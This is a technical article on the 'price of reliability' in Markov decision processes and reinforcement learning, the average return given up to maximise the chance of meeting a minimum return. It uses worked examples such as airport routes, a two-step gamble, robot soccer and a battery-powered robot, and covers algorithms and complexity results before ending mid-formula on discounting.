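# The price of reliability: how much average return is given up to make a minimum return more likely

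## Average return and the chance of meeting a minimum

The price of reliability is the average return that a decision maker gives up to have the best possible chance of earning some minimum. The idea belongs to the theory of sequential decisions under uncertainty, which operations researchers developed for problems such as stock control and routing. The theory now also underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. A plan with a high average return can still often fall short of the minimum, so someone who needs a certain sum, or has to arrive by a certain time, may sensibly prefer a plan that earns less on average but fails less often. Most work in the field, however, treats the plan with the highest average return as the best.

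### States, actions and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a decision maker, called the agent, and everything outside the agent, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the environment. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, both of which may depend partly on chance. A table of probabilities p(s′, r | s, a) fully describes the model. Each entry is the probability of moving to state s′ and receiving reward r after taking action a in state s.

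"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the state must therefore contain everything from the past that matters for the future, so the modeller has to define it that way.

A drive to the airport fits the model. The states are the junctions, the actions are the roads out of each junction, and the reward for taking a road is minus the number of minutes spent on it. One complete drive is an episode, which goes from a starting state to an end state, and the next episode starts afresh. The return, written G, is the sum of the rewards in one episode, so a drive of 50 minutes has a return of −50. When a process has no natural end, modellers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, with γ below 1. This keeps the total finite as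 long as the rewards are bounded.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Because traffic is random, a driver who always follows the same policy will still get different returns on different days. Each policy therefore has a distribution of returns, and ranking policies requires deciding which feature of that distribution matters.

### Two objectives

The usual objective is to maximize the expected return, E[G], and a policy that does so is called mean-optimal. The alternative is to fix a threshold ρ, the minimum return that counts as success, and maximize the policy's reliability, P(G ≥ ρ), which is the probability that its return meets the threshold.

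Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, motivate the second objective with a traveller who cares more about catching a plane than about the expected travel time. As an invented example, suppose the gate closes in 60 minutes, so ρ = −60. The motorway takes 40 minutes on four days out of five and 90 minutes on the fifth, which averages 50. A back road always takes 55. The motorway is the mean-optimal route, but a traveller who uses it misses one flight in five. Taking the back road adds five minutes to the average travel time and ensures that the traveller always makes the flight.

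Deadlines and quotas of this kind are common. Xu and Mannor mention financial contracts that pay out when a particular event occurs, and aircraft design, where engineers want to minimize the chance of a critical failure. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) adds games in which a player needs a minimum score to advance, and messages that must cross a network by a deadline.

The average return can be calculated from the chances of exceeding each possible minimum. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard identity that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward equals the area under the curve that plots the probability of exceeding a threshold against the threshold. For example, a policy that earns 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half exceeds every threshold below 0.2 for certain and every threshold from 0.2 up to 0.8 with probability one half. The area is therefore 0.2 × 1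 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the mean. Maximising the mean thus maximises reliability averaged over all thresholds, even when only one threshold matters, as it does for someone with a plane to catch.

There is also a reasonable theoretical case for judging policies by a single threshold. P(G ≥ ρ) is the expected value of a score that is 1 when the return meets the threshold and 0 when it falls short. White (1988) points out in *Mean, Variance, and Probabilistic Criteria in Finite Markov Decision Processes* that ranking policies by their chance of reaching a target therefore satisfies all the axioms of expected utility theory. Xu and Mannor also cite surveys and experiments going back to the 1950s which found that people mostly think of risk as failing to reach a goal they have set.

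The 0-or-1 score is also a weakness, because it treats missing the flight by a minute the same as missing it by three hours and gives nothing extra for arriving early. Chatterjee, Novotny and colleagues criticise both objectives in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, which deals with models where the agent sees only part of the state. Maximising the expected payoff may permit unlikely but very bad outcomes, while maximising the chance of reaching a threshold does nothing to improve the payoff beyond it. White also cites work by Beja in which probabilistic criteria sometimes lead to quite questionable choices.

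### A two-step gamble

Xu and Mannor give an example small enough to solve by hand. In the first step, the agent has no choice and receives +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second step, it can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that yields +1 or −2 with equal probability. The threshold is 0, so the agent succeeds if its total reward is at least 0.

If the agent may take the first result into account, it has four deterministic policies. Xu and Mannor give the chance of success for the first three in the table, and the other figures follow by arithmetic from the set-up.

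| Policy in the second step | Possible returns | Mean return | Chance of ending at 0 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 0 | +1 (50%), −1 (50%) | 0 | 50% |
| Always gamble | +2, 0, −1, −3 (25% each) | −0.5 | 50% |
| Gamble only after a loss | +1 (50%), 0 (25%), −3 (25%) | −0.25 | 75% |
| Gamble only after a win | +2 (25%), −1 (75%) | −0.25 | 25% |

The gamble lowers the return by 0.5 on average, so the mean-optimal policy never takes it. The most reliable policy gambles only after a loss, which happens in half of all episodes, so its mean return is 0.25 lower, but its chance of success rises from 50% to 75%. Choosing between policies at random cannot raise this above 75%, because the success rate of a mixture is a weighted average of the success rates of its policies.

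In this example, as in much larger problems, the best action for an agent trying to meet a minimum depends on what it has earned so far. An agent that maximises the mean can ignore the first result, since the sure option is better by half a point either way. For an agent that wants to finish at 0 or above, the first result determines which option is better. If the agent knows only that it has reached the second step, it has to act the same way after a win as after a loss, and cannot have more than a 50% chance of doing so. Making the running total part of the state solves this problem. Xu and Mannor prove that a policy needs no other information about the past, although finding the best policy is still computationally hard in general.

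The other is that taking risks can make an agent more reliable, whereas on the road to the airport the cautious choice was the reliable one. After a loss, the sure option guarantees failure, and a bad bet is the only way back to 0. The most reliable policy therefore has a wider spread of results than the mean-optimal policy. It ends at −3 in a quarter of episodes, an outcome that the mean-optimal policy never produces, and its variance is about 2.7, compared with 1.

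Counting a return of exactly 0 as success also matters. If the agent had to finish strictly above 0, a successful gamble after a loss would no longer be enough. The best attainable chance would then be 50%, and the sure option would achieve it without lowering the average return.

### Gambling when behind

Sport is a natural example, because a narrow loss is worth no more than a heavy one. *Thresholded Rewards* (McMillen and Veloso, 2007) studies a simplified game of robot soccer with 120 time steps and three styles of play. In each step, balanced play gives each side a 5% chance of scoring. Offensive play gives the team a 25% chance and its opponent 50%, while defensive play gives the team 1% and its opponent 2%. Balanced play is the only style that does not lose goals on average, so a team that maximises its expected goal difference uses it throughout. That team wins 44.2% of its games,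 loses 44.2% and draws the rest.

McMillen and Veloso then scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and computed the policy with the best expected score. This policy attacks when the team is well behind and defends when it is well ahead, and it switches to either at smaller gaps as time runs out. With it, the team wins about 50% of its games and loses 35%, even though its expected goal difference falls below zero. In 5,000 randomly generated games, the opponent was always slightly more likely to score, with the team's scoring chance at least nine-tenths of its opponent's. The goal-difference policy averaged −0.07 on the win-draw-loss scale in these games, and the new policy averaged 0.20. When McMillen and Veloso varied the opponent's strength in the original game, the new policy's advantage was greatest when the teams were well matched.

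Ice hockey teams face the same choice when they are behind late in a game and can replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker. Asness and Brown's *Pulling the Goalie* (2018) modelled the decision using scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. Zaman and Tan's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account* gives a version of these figures in which each full-strength team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Removing the goalkeeper raises the trailing team's chance to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.3%. This worsens the trailing team's average goal difference by about one goal every seven minutes. But if the team is one goal behind with ten seconds left, it triples the chance of drawing level, and conceding another goal doesn't matter because the team would lose anyway.

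In the model, the best time for a team one goal down to pull its goalkeeper is with 370 seconds left, while coaches have tended to wait until the last minute or so. Asness and Brown's draft of March 2018 used much lower scoring rates for the period without a goalkeeper and still gave 340 seconds, so the result depends little on the exact rates. It does depend on the position of the puck, which their model leaves out. Zaman and Tan added it, and also assumed that a coach who changes his mind has to wait a minute to get the goalkeeper back. They found that the best time was 550 seconds before the end for a team about to restart play in its opponent's zone, and 10 seconds for a team restarting in its own.

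### Other ways to look beyond the mean

The threshold objective is one of several risk criteria, and they can disagree sharply. The two-step gamble shows how.

With a variance penalty, the agent maximises the mean minus some multiple of the variance, which penalises unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. It would always take the sure 0, because that policy has both the highest mean and the smallest variance. Worst-case optimisation chooses the policy whose lowest possible return is highest. It also favours the sure 0 over gambling after a loss, because the lowest return is −1 compared with −3. Conditional value at risk is the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst quarter. The sure 0 beats gambling after a loss on this measure whatever the fraction, with −1 compared with −3 over the worst quarter and −1 compared with −1.5 over the worst half.

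Value at risk is closely related to the chance of meeting a minimum. It is a quantile of the return, the level that the return falls to or below with a given probability. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) explains the connection with the example of a farmer worried about the harvest. The farmer can fix the threshold and ask how likely the yield is to fall below 2 tons, or fix the probability and ask what yield to count on with 90% confidence. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) makes the connection exact and uses it to turn the search for the best quantile into a series of threshold problems.

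Which option ranks higher still depends on the chosen probability level. At the 40% level, gambling after a loss has a value at risk of 0 and the sure option has −1, so gambling ranks higher. At the 20% level, the sure option ranks higher because its value at risk is still −1, while that of gambling is −3.

All of these criteria address the risk of bad luck when the agent knows the correct probabilities, whereas robust methods mostly address the risk that the agent's probabilities are wrong.

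### From target levels to reinforcement learning

Researchers have considered more than the mean since at least 1952, when Harry Markowitz wrote about choosing investments by mean and variance. In 1972, Howard and Matheson added a form of risk aversion to MDPs with an exponential utility function. Criteria based on a target level had appeared by the 1980s. White's 1988 survey describes a routing problem for which Henig had defined both a "target criterion", the chance of exceeding a given level, and a "percentile criterion". Henig assumed normally distributed returns to keep the problem manageable.

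White then treated the general discounted case in *Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes* (1993), which gives an equation that the best policy must satisfy, proves that such a policy exists, and provides algorithms to find it. Toyonaga and Nakao (2000), in *Numerical Enclosure for the Optimal Threshold Probability in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, noted that White's error estimate for one of these algorithms was not in a computable form. Filar, Krass and Ross (1995) maximised a percentile of the long-run average reward. Xia and Pan consider that setting rather restricted, because in many MDPs the long-run average settles on a single value, so there is little risk to manage.

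After that the idea appeared in several fields under different names, which makes the literature hard to search. *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, by Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, credits Yu, Lin and Yan (1998) with the "risk-sensitive MDP", in which a planner maximises the chance of keeping the total cost within a limit. Transport researchers have worked on the "stochastic on-time arrival problem" since Fan and Nie formulated it in 2006. McMillen and Veloso used the term "thresholded rewards", and Xu and Mannor, in 2011, used "probabilistic goals". These groups did not always know of one another. For example, Xu and Mannor believed that nobody had yet studied the criterion for discounted problems, although White had done so eighteen years earlier.

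Farhi introduced the objective to reinforcement learning in 2025 as "reliable reinforcement learning". Farhi's version of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, tracks the return still needed to reach the threshold. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a range of thresholds instead of one. It maximises the logarithm of the probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, which gives extra weight to the thresholds that a policy seldom exceeds.

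## Defining the price of reliability

Write V* for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve, and q*(ρ) for the highest attainable probability of a return of at least ρ. Several policies may reach that probability, and some of them may earn more on average than others. The price of reliability is V* minus the average return of the best earner among them:

price(ρ) = V* − max{ E[G_π] : π maximises P(G_π ≥ ρ) }

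where G_π is the return under policy π. This gives 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 for the two-step gamble and −50 − (−55) = 5 minutes for the drive to the airport.

The price is never negative, because no policy averages more than V*. It is zero whenever a mean-optimal policy is also the most reliable one. For the traveller, this would happen if the gate closed in 90 minutes instead of 60, because the motorway would then always be fast enough. The price is also zero for a minimum that no policy can reach, since every policy then has zero probability of success and the tie is broken by choosing the one with the highest average. A price of zero is therefore hard to interpret without q*(ρ).

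### Ties between equally reliable policies

The maximum in the formula is a rule for breaking ties, and it can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Corlay and Sibel (2023), in *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process*, use a textbook example in which a battery-powered robot collects empty cans. The battery is either high or low, and at each step the robot can search, wait or recharge. Searching earns 0.9, waiting earns 0.4 and leaves the battery as it is, and recharging earns nothing but returns the battery to high. A search on a high battery has a 20% chance of running it down to low. A search on a low battery has a 20% chance of draining it completely. If that happens, the robot loses 1 instead of earning 0.9 and starts again with a high battery. Each step's reward counts for 0.8 times as much as the previous step's.

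Starting from a low battery, a robot that always searches has the highest average return, 3.18, but sometimes gets less than 2. Corlay and Sibel compare it with a robot that waits whenever the battery is low. This second robot always waits, so its return is always exactly 2. Someone who needs a return of 2 might conclude that the price of reliability is 1.18, or 37% of the searching robot's average.

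With the same parameters, a robot that recharges when the battery is low and searches when it is high also never earns less than 2. In its worst possible run, every search immediately runs the battery down, so the rewards alternate between 0 and 0.9, which gives a discounted return of 0.72 / (1 − 0.64) = 2. The robot's average return is 3.10, so the price at a threshold of 2 is at most 0.08, about a fifteenth of the first figure. The price may be lower still, because a robot that also kept track of its earnings could take more risks once it was safely ahead.

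Corlay and Sibel's algorithm picks an action with the highest probability of exceeding the threshold and has no rule for breaking ties. The loss computed from the output of such an algorithm can be anywhere between the price of reliability and the loss of the worst-earning reliable policy. In this example, waiting is the worst-earning reliable policy, because any policy that is certain to earn at least 2 must average at least 2.

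*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) also breaks ties by average return, but it averages only over successes. Among the policies most likely to reach a goal, it uses one with the highest expected reward given that the goal is reached. Suppose two policies each succeed three times out of four. One earns 10 when it succeeds and loses 100 when it fails, and the other earns 9 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. The conditional rule would choose the first, although its overall average is −17.5 and the second's is 6.75. Since V* counts failures as well as successes, the price has to use the overall average.

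### The cost of a stated level

Many decision makers do not need the best possible chance, only a good enough one. For a required probability α, the cost is

cost(ρ, α) = V* − max{ E[G_π] : P(G_π ≥ ρ) ≥ α }

Operations researchers call the condition on the right a chance constraint. The average return given up is zero for any α at which a mean-optimal policy already satisfies the constraint. It never falls as α rises, and at α = q*(ρ) it equals the price of reliability. No policy satisfies the constraint when α is above q*(ρ).

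The two quantities can differ greatly even when α is close to q*(ρ). Suppose there is a third road to the airport, which takes 51 minutes on average and gets the traveller there in time on 999 days out of 1,000. The price of reliability is still five minutes, because only the back road never fails, but a 99% chance of catching the flight adds only about one minute to the average journey. Most of the price comes from the last tenth of a percentage point, which few travellers would think worth the extra time. When the most reliable policy is certain or nearly certain to succeed, it is worth also reporting how much average return is given up to reach a round figure such as 95% or 99%.

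*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) is a recent example of the stated-level form. It describes a program that chooses which of several language models should answer each of a user's prompts. The program tries to keep computing costs down, but the share of satisfactory answers must reach a target with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is less than one half. This condition applies to the share actually achieved, not just its expected value. Even a policy based on each model's true probability of satisfying the user must therefore have an expected share slightly above the target, to leave room for bad luck.

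In that problem, the minimum applies to satisfaction and the sacrifice is measured in computing cost. The formulas above use the same return for both, but they work just as well with two different quantities, as long as the analyst states which is which.

### The baseline

The two averages in the formula must come from the same set of policies. In the two-step gamble, the price is zero for an agent that cannot see the first result, because the sure option already gives it the best possible chance of reaching the minimum return. Seeing the first result raises the price to 0.25 only because it makes a better chance possible, so a higher price can be a sign of better options.

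The price of reliability is measured against the policy with the best average, even if a different policy is already in use. If a taxi firm's usual route takes 53 minutes on average, the back road takes two minutes longer. That difference helps the firm decide whether to switch, but it understates the price of reliability by three minutes, because the fastest route averages 50 minutes. If the usual route took 58 minutes, the loss measured against it would be negative.

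The 2026 work on language models compares its program with a different baseline, a policy that knows the true satisfaction probabilities and has to meet the same target. The difference between them shows how much is lost by having to learn these probabilities. Measuring the loss due to the target itself would require comparing two equally well-informed policies, only one of which had to meet it.

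Transport researchers have a "price of risk aversion", for which the baseline is the behaviour of a whole population. In *Asymptotically Tight Bounds for Inefficiency in Risk-Averse Selfish Routing*, Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses consider a network in which roads slow down as more drivers use them. They compare the total expected travel time when all drivers dislike variance with the total when all drivers care only about the mean. Both totals are for traffic in equilibrium, where no driver can do better by changing route. The price of risk aversion is the highest possible ratio of the first total to the second in a given class of networks.

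In the smallest example from Lianeas and colleagues, which has four junctions, drivers who care only about the mean split evenly between two routes and each take 1 unit of time. Drivers who dislike variance avoid the two roads with uncertain travel times and all end up on a third route, which then takes 1 + 2γκ. Here γ measures how much drivers dislike variance, and κ is a cap on the ratio of variance to mean on any road. With n junctions, the ratio of the second travel time to the first can reach 1 + γκn/2 when n is a power of two.

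Most of this loss comes from congestion, which a single driver with negligible influence on traffic does not cause. Drivers who each pick their own fastest route also do not minimise total travel time, so the baseline is not the best possible outcome. Risk aversion could therefore reduce total travel time in some networks, whereas a single decision maker who starts from V* can only lose.

### Absolute loss, percentages and rates

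A ratio makes sense for total travel time, which is always positive and has a natural zero, but returns often have neither property. In the two-step gamble, V* is 0, so the loss can't be expressed as a percentage of it. On the airport trip, dividing the loss of 5 by the average return of −50 gives −10%, which looks like a gain.

The percentage also depends on where the analyst puts the zero, so dropping the minus sign does not solve the problem. If the return is measured by travel time, the motorway averages 50 minutes and the back road 55, a loss of 10%. If it is measured by the minutes to spare before the gate closes, the motorway averages 10 and the back road 5, a loss of 50%. The roads, the 5-minute difference and the chances of catching the flight are the same in both cases.

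Adding a constant c to every return leaves the price unchanged but changes the percentage from price/V* to price/(V* + c). In the two-step gamble, playing for reliability would lose 25% of the average with a starting stake of 1, but 0.25% with a starting stake of 100. Reporting the price as an absolute loss in stated units avoids these problems. A percentage is a reasonable addition when returns are always positive and zero has a clear meaning, as with a firm's revenue.

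Another option is to divide the price by the gain in reliability. The back road adds five minutes to the average trip and raises the chance of catching the flight by 20 percentage points, or 0.25 minutes per point. That is 25 extra minutes of travel for each missed flight avoided, which the traveller can compare with the trouble of missing one. If several policies are mean-optimal, the gain should be measured from the most reliable of them, because reaching that level gives up no average return.

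A rate of this kind averages over very unequal steps. With the third road available, the first 19.9 points require one extra minute, or about 0.05 minutes per point. The last 0.1 point requires four more minutes, or 40 minutes per point.

### A price read off the maximum-probability curve

Farhi uses the term "price of reliability" for a different trade-off, between the minimum return and the probability of reaching it. The maximum-probability curve plots the best attainable probability, q*(ρ), against the threshold ρ. The curve falls as ρ rises because a higher minimum is harder to reach. Raising the threshold from r₁ to r₂ lowers the best attainable probability from p₁ to p₂, and Farhi treats p₁ − p₂ as the price of that increase. Conversely, r₂ − r₁ is the price of raising reliability from p₂ to p₁.

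For routing, the threshold is a time budget, and the curve rises because more time makes arrival more likely. In Farhi's example, raising the budget from 80 to 90 time units raises the chance of arriving in time by 48 percentage points, from 36% to 84%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 5 × 5 grid of roads that Farhi describes, where budgets only go up to 30 and a driver starting from the same corner is almost certain to arrive in time with about 23. They are best taken as an illustration of how to read the curve.

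This price is the difference between two thresholds, not between two average returns. Farhi describes the move from r₁ to r₂ as a gain "in expected reward", but the curve does not show expected rewards. In the example of the motorway and the back road, a traveller with a budget of 50 minutes has at best an 80% chance of arriving in time, by taking the motorway. With a budget of 90 minutes, the motorway gives a 100% chance. In Farhi's terms, the price of those 20 percentage points of reliability is 40 minutes, but the traveller takes the same road in both cases, and the average journey time is 50 minutes in both.

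At other points the best policy does change. In Farhi's grid, a driver at the central junction should turn one way if less than about 17 time units remain and another way if more remain. Farhi notes that the most reliable route may have a longer expected travel time, but does not report how much longer. Calculating the difference would require the average travel times of the fastest policy and the most reliable one for the same budget.

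Farhi's figure is the right one for someone who can still choose the budget, such as a courier firm promising a delivery time or a traveller deciding when to leave home. They need to know how much time to allow for a given level of confidence. If the traveller's departure time and flight are both fixed, the budget is fixed too, and the traveller can only choose between policies. The price defined by average return applies to that choice.

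Reading the curve from probability to threshold gives a quantile. The highest minimum that a decision maker can secure with probability α is

ρ*(α) = max{ ρ : q*(ρ) ≥ α }

The highest minimum return that an agent can secure with a given probability is the best value at risk that any policy can achieve, apart from a difference in convention. Farhi's price is the difference between two such quantiles, each with its own best policy. The convention matters when returns are discrete. In the two-step gamble, 0 is the highest minimum that the agent can secure with a probability of 75%. But Marthe and colleagues define value at risk at the 25% level as the lowest value x for which the chance of a return of x or less is at least 25%. For the policy that gambles after a loss, this value is −3, because a return of −3 has a probability of 25%. At any level slightly above 25%, it is 0.

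Earlier work on routing already measured prices in time budgets. In *Robust routing, its price, and the tradeoff*, Manseur, Farhi and colleagues (2020) modified the method that maximises the chance of arriving in time so that it favours routes with reliable detours in case a road is blocked. They tested it first on a network without changing traffic and then in a traffic simulator. Routes with good detours may be slower or less dependable when nothing goes wrong, and Manseur and colleagues measure this "price of robustness" in travel time budget and reliability. The price here can therefore include a lower chance of arriving in time, whereas in Farhi's later article it is what the driver gives up to raise that chance.

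### What the curve implies about average returns

Two decision makers can have the same maximum-probability curve but different prices of reliability. Suppose the first has only one option, which returns 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the second can choose between a certain 1 and an option that returns 0 or 3 with equal probability. For both, the best chance of reaching a threshold is 100% for thresholds up to 1, 50% for thresholds above 1 and up to 3, and zero for higher thresholds. The first has no choice to make, so the price is zero at every threshold. The second could average 1.5 but must take the certain 1 to guarantee a return of at least 1, so the price at a threshold of 1 is 0.5.

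The maximum-probability curve does, however, limit the price when returns are never negative, as with rewards between 0 and 1. A policy's average return is then the area under its tail curve, the plot of P(G_π ≥ t) against t. The maximum-probability curve is at least as high as every policy's tail curve at every point, so the area A under it is at least as large as any policy's average return. In particular, V* ≤ A.

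A limit in the other direction comes from the most reliable policy. It earns at least ρ with probability q*(ρ) and at least 0 the rest of the time, so its average is at least ρ·q*(ρ). Subtracting one limit from the other gives

price(ρ) ≤ A − ρ·q*(ρ)

If V* is known, it can replace A and makes the limit tighter.

The two-step gamble can serve as a test if the agent starts with a stake of 3, which makes the worst result 0. The stake raises every return and the threshold by 3, but the price of reliability remains 0.25.

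| Threshold, including the stake | Highest attainable probability | Probability under the mean-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Above 2, up to 3 | 75% | 50% |
| Above 3, up to 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Above 4, up to 5 | 25% | 0% |

The area under the maximum-probability curve is 2 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.5, and the area under the mean-optimal policy's curve is 3, which is V*. At a threshold of 3, the price is at most 3.5 − 3 × 0.75 = 1.25, or 3 − 3 × 0.75 = 0.75 if V* is known. Both limits are correct, but they are well above the true price of 0.25 because they are calculated as if every success only just met the threshold and every failure earned nothing.

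The difference between the two areas, 0.5, adds up, over all thresholds, how far the mean-optimal policy's probability falls below the best attainable one. If the areas were equal, the mean-optimal policy would be the most reliable one at every threshold, and the price would always be zero. A positive difference means that the policy falls short at some thresholds, but it doesn't measure how much average return would have to be given up to do better.

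If the reliable policy is certain to return at least ρ and no return can exceed M, the price is at most M − ρ, because V* is at most M and the policy averages at least ρ. This holds even if some returns are negative. The can-collecting robot can never earn more than 0.9 / (1 − 0.8) = 4.5, so the price of guaranteeing a return of 2 is at most 2.5. Knowing V* lowers this bound to 1.18, the loss of the robot that only waits, and finding a better safe policy lowers it to 0.08.

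A policy's average travel time is the area above its on-time probability curve and below 100%, taken over all budgets. The area above the maximum-probability curve is therefore a lower limit on the average time of any policy. With the motorway and the back road, the best chance of arriving is zero for budgets below 40 minutes, 80% from 40 to 55 minutes and 100% after that. The area above this curve is 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 43 minutes, while the lowest average any policy achieves is 50. A driver who is certain to arrive within 60 minutes averages at most 60, so the price of that certainty is at most 60 − 43 = 17 minutes, though it is actually 5.

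By the same reasoning, Farhi's two points give a little information about averages. No policy has more than a 36% chance of arriving within 80 time units, or more than an 84% chance of arriving within 90, so every policy's average travel time is at least 0.64 × 80 + 0.16 × 10 = 52.8 units. The points give no upper limit on the average for the most reliable policy with a budget of 90, because that policy is late on 16% of trips and the curve up to 90 does not show how late.

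## Computing the most reliable policy without overstating its cost

The price of reliability is V*, the highest average return of any policy, minus the highest average return among the most reliable policies. Standard methods for MDPs compute V*, but the second average is harder to find. If an algorithm returns one of the most reliable policies but not the one with the highest average return, the computed price is too high. If it returns a policy that is not quite the most reliable, the computed price can be too high or too low.

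### Adding the return still needed to the state

As the two-step gamble showed, the most reliable action can depend on the return so far, so the state has to record it. The general method does this by adding the return still needed, x, which starts at ρ and changes to x − r after a reward of r. It then replaces the original rewards with a single reward of 1, which the agent receives at the end if x is zero or less. The expected value of this reward is the probability of success, so any method that maximises average return will maximise reliability when applied to the augmented state (s, x).

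Xu and Mannor record the reward collected so far instead, which carries the same information when the threshold is fixed. Xia and Pan count down, as White did in 1993. Counting down lets one table work for every threshold, because the threshold only sets the starting value of x. Xia and Pan require the return to exceed the target, so anyone who counts a return equal to the threshold as success has to set the target just below it.

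For an episode of n steps without discounting, the calculation runs backwards from the end. Let qₖ(s, x) be the highest attainable probability of success with k steps left. Then

q₀(s, x) = 1 if x ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

qₖ(s, x) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · qₖ₋₁(s′, x − r)

where the sum covers every possible next state s′ and reward r. For a starting state s₀, the value qₙ(s₀, ρ) is the highest attainable reliability, q*(ρ).

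The price requires a second pass. For each augmented state, let Bₖ(s, x) be the set of actions that attain the maximum above. Starting from m₀ = 0, compute

mₖ(s, x) = max over a in Bₖ(s, x) of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · [r + mₖ₋₁(s′, x − r)]

with the original rewards. A policy has the highest attainable reliability exactly when it picks from these sets at every augmented state it can reach. The second pass therefore considers all of the most reliable policies and no others, and the price is V* − mₙ(s₀, ρ).

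The can-collecting robot illustrates both passes. Suppose it has only two steps, rewards are not discounted, its battery is low, and it needs a total reward of 0.8. The rewards and probabilities are the same as before. The table gives the four situations the robot can be in after one step.

| After the first step | Return still needed | Best chance of success | Actions with that chance | Best earner among them |
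|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery, having waited | 0.4 | 100% | Wait | Wait (0.4) |
| High battery, having recharged | 0.8 | 100% | Search | Search (0.9) |
| Low battery, after a successful search | −0.1 | 100% | Wait, recharge | Wait (0.4) |
| High battery, after a failed search | 1.8 | 0% | All three | Search (0.9) |

In the first step, waiting and recharging both lead to certain success, while searching gives an 80% chance. Waiting twice earns 0.8, but recharging and then searching earns 0.9, so the second pass selects recharging. Searching in both steps earns the highest average, 1.116, so the price of reliability is 0.216. An algorithm that broke the tie in favour of waiting would give a price of 0.316, almost 50% higher.

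### Why large problems are hard

The recursion's table can be very large. If all rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, the total over n steps lies between −nK and nK, and Xu and Mannor's augmented problem has about 2nK states for each original one. With 10 original states, 20 steps and rewards of up to 100 euros, that is about 40,000 states. Measuring the same rewards in cents raises it to 4 million. Computer scientists call this method pseudo-polynomial because the work grows with the size of the numbers, not with their number of digits.

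Xu and Mannor also show that a method without this weakness probably does not exist. They prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection from a set of items, each with a value and a weight, has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W.

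Their MDP offers the agent one item at a time. If the agent skips the item, it earns nothing and moves on. If it takes an item of value v and weight w, it earns v but has only a 1/2ʷ chance of avoiding a penalty so large that it can no longer reach V. The chance of never incurring the penalty is therefore one half raised to the total weight of the items taken. A policy with at least a 1/2ᵂ chance of earning V exists exactly when the answer to the knapsack question is yes.

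For example, suppose that three items have values 3, 4 and 5 and weights 1, 2 and 3, and that V is 7 and W is 3. An agent that takes the first two items earns 7 with probability 1/8. Every other selection worth at least 7 weighs more, so it has a lower chance. The highest attainable reliability is 1/8, which is 1/2³, so the answer is yes.

The proof depends on how the MDP stores its probabilities. In ordinary binary notation, 1/2ʷ takes about w digits, so the translation from knapsack is short only when the weights are small, and knapsack problems with small weights are easy to solve. The proof works if the MDP can store such probabilities as exponents.

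The problem is hard even without this convention. Suppose the agent has no choices, and a fair coin toss at each step decides whether the reward is zero or a whole number fixed for that step. The chance that the return reaches ρ is then the fraction of all selections of those numbers that add up to at least ρ. Counting such selections is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, so even evaluating one policy can be intractable when the numbers are large.

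### Rounding the rewards

When rewards are not whole numbers, Xu and Mannor round each one down to a multiple of some small step δ. Over n steps, this lowers the total by less than nδ. They prove that if π̂ is the best policy for the rounded rewards, then for every policy π

P(G_π ≥ ρ + nδ) ≤ P(G_π̂ ≥ ρ)

The computed policy is therefore at least as likely to reach the threshold as any policy is to reach a threshold nδ higher. Setting δ = ε/n limits the difference between the two thresholds to ε, and the running time then grows polynomially with 1/ε.

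This limits the error in the threshold but not the error in the probability, which can be large. Suppose one policy earns exactly 0.19 in each of ten steps, and another earns either 0.2 in every step or nothing in any, with equal probability. With a threshold of 1.9, the first policy always succeeds and has the higher average, so the price is zero. But if rewards are rounded down to tenths, the first policy appears to earn only 1 in total and never to succeed. The algorithm then chooses the second policy, which succeeds half the time and averages 1, so the price appears to be 0.9. The bound still holds, because no policy can reach 2.9.

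A second run on the same grid, with the target lowered from ρ to ρ − nδ, would reveal the problem. The true value q*(ρ) always lies between the best chances of reaching ρ and ρ − nδ with rounded rewards, or equals one of them. In this example, the two runs give 50% and 100%, a clear sign that the grid is too coarse.

The bound also does not cover average returns. Rounding can break a tie in reliability between two policies, which may exclude the one with the higher average return, or make two policies appear equally reliable when they are not. The chosen policy's average return and reliability should both be recalculated with the original rewards.

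Treating nearly equal probabilities as ties has a similar effect. On the trip to the airport, a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points would make the back road tie with the road that gets the traveller there in time on 999 days out of 1,000. The average time given up for reliability would then appear to fall from five minutes to one, but one minute is what the traveller gives up for a 99.8% chance of arriving in time.

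A program can also misclassify a return that exactly equals the threshold because of how computers store decimals. Adding 0.1 ten times in standard floating-point arithmetic gives slightly less than 1, so the program would record a miss at a threshold of 1. Storing the rewards as whole numbers of tenths avoids this.

### Discounting changes the need, not the probability

With discounting, the return G equals r + γG′, where r is the next reward and G′ is the return from the following step onwards. G reaches x exactly when G′ reaches (x − r)/γ, so this is the new return still needed. The recursion becomes

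q(s, x) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · q(s′, (x − r)/γ)

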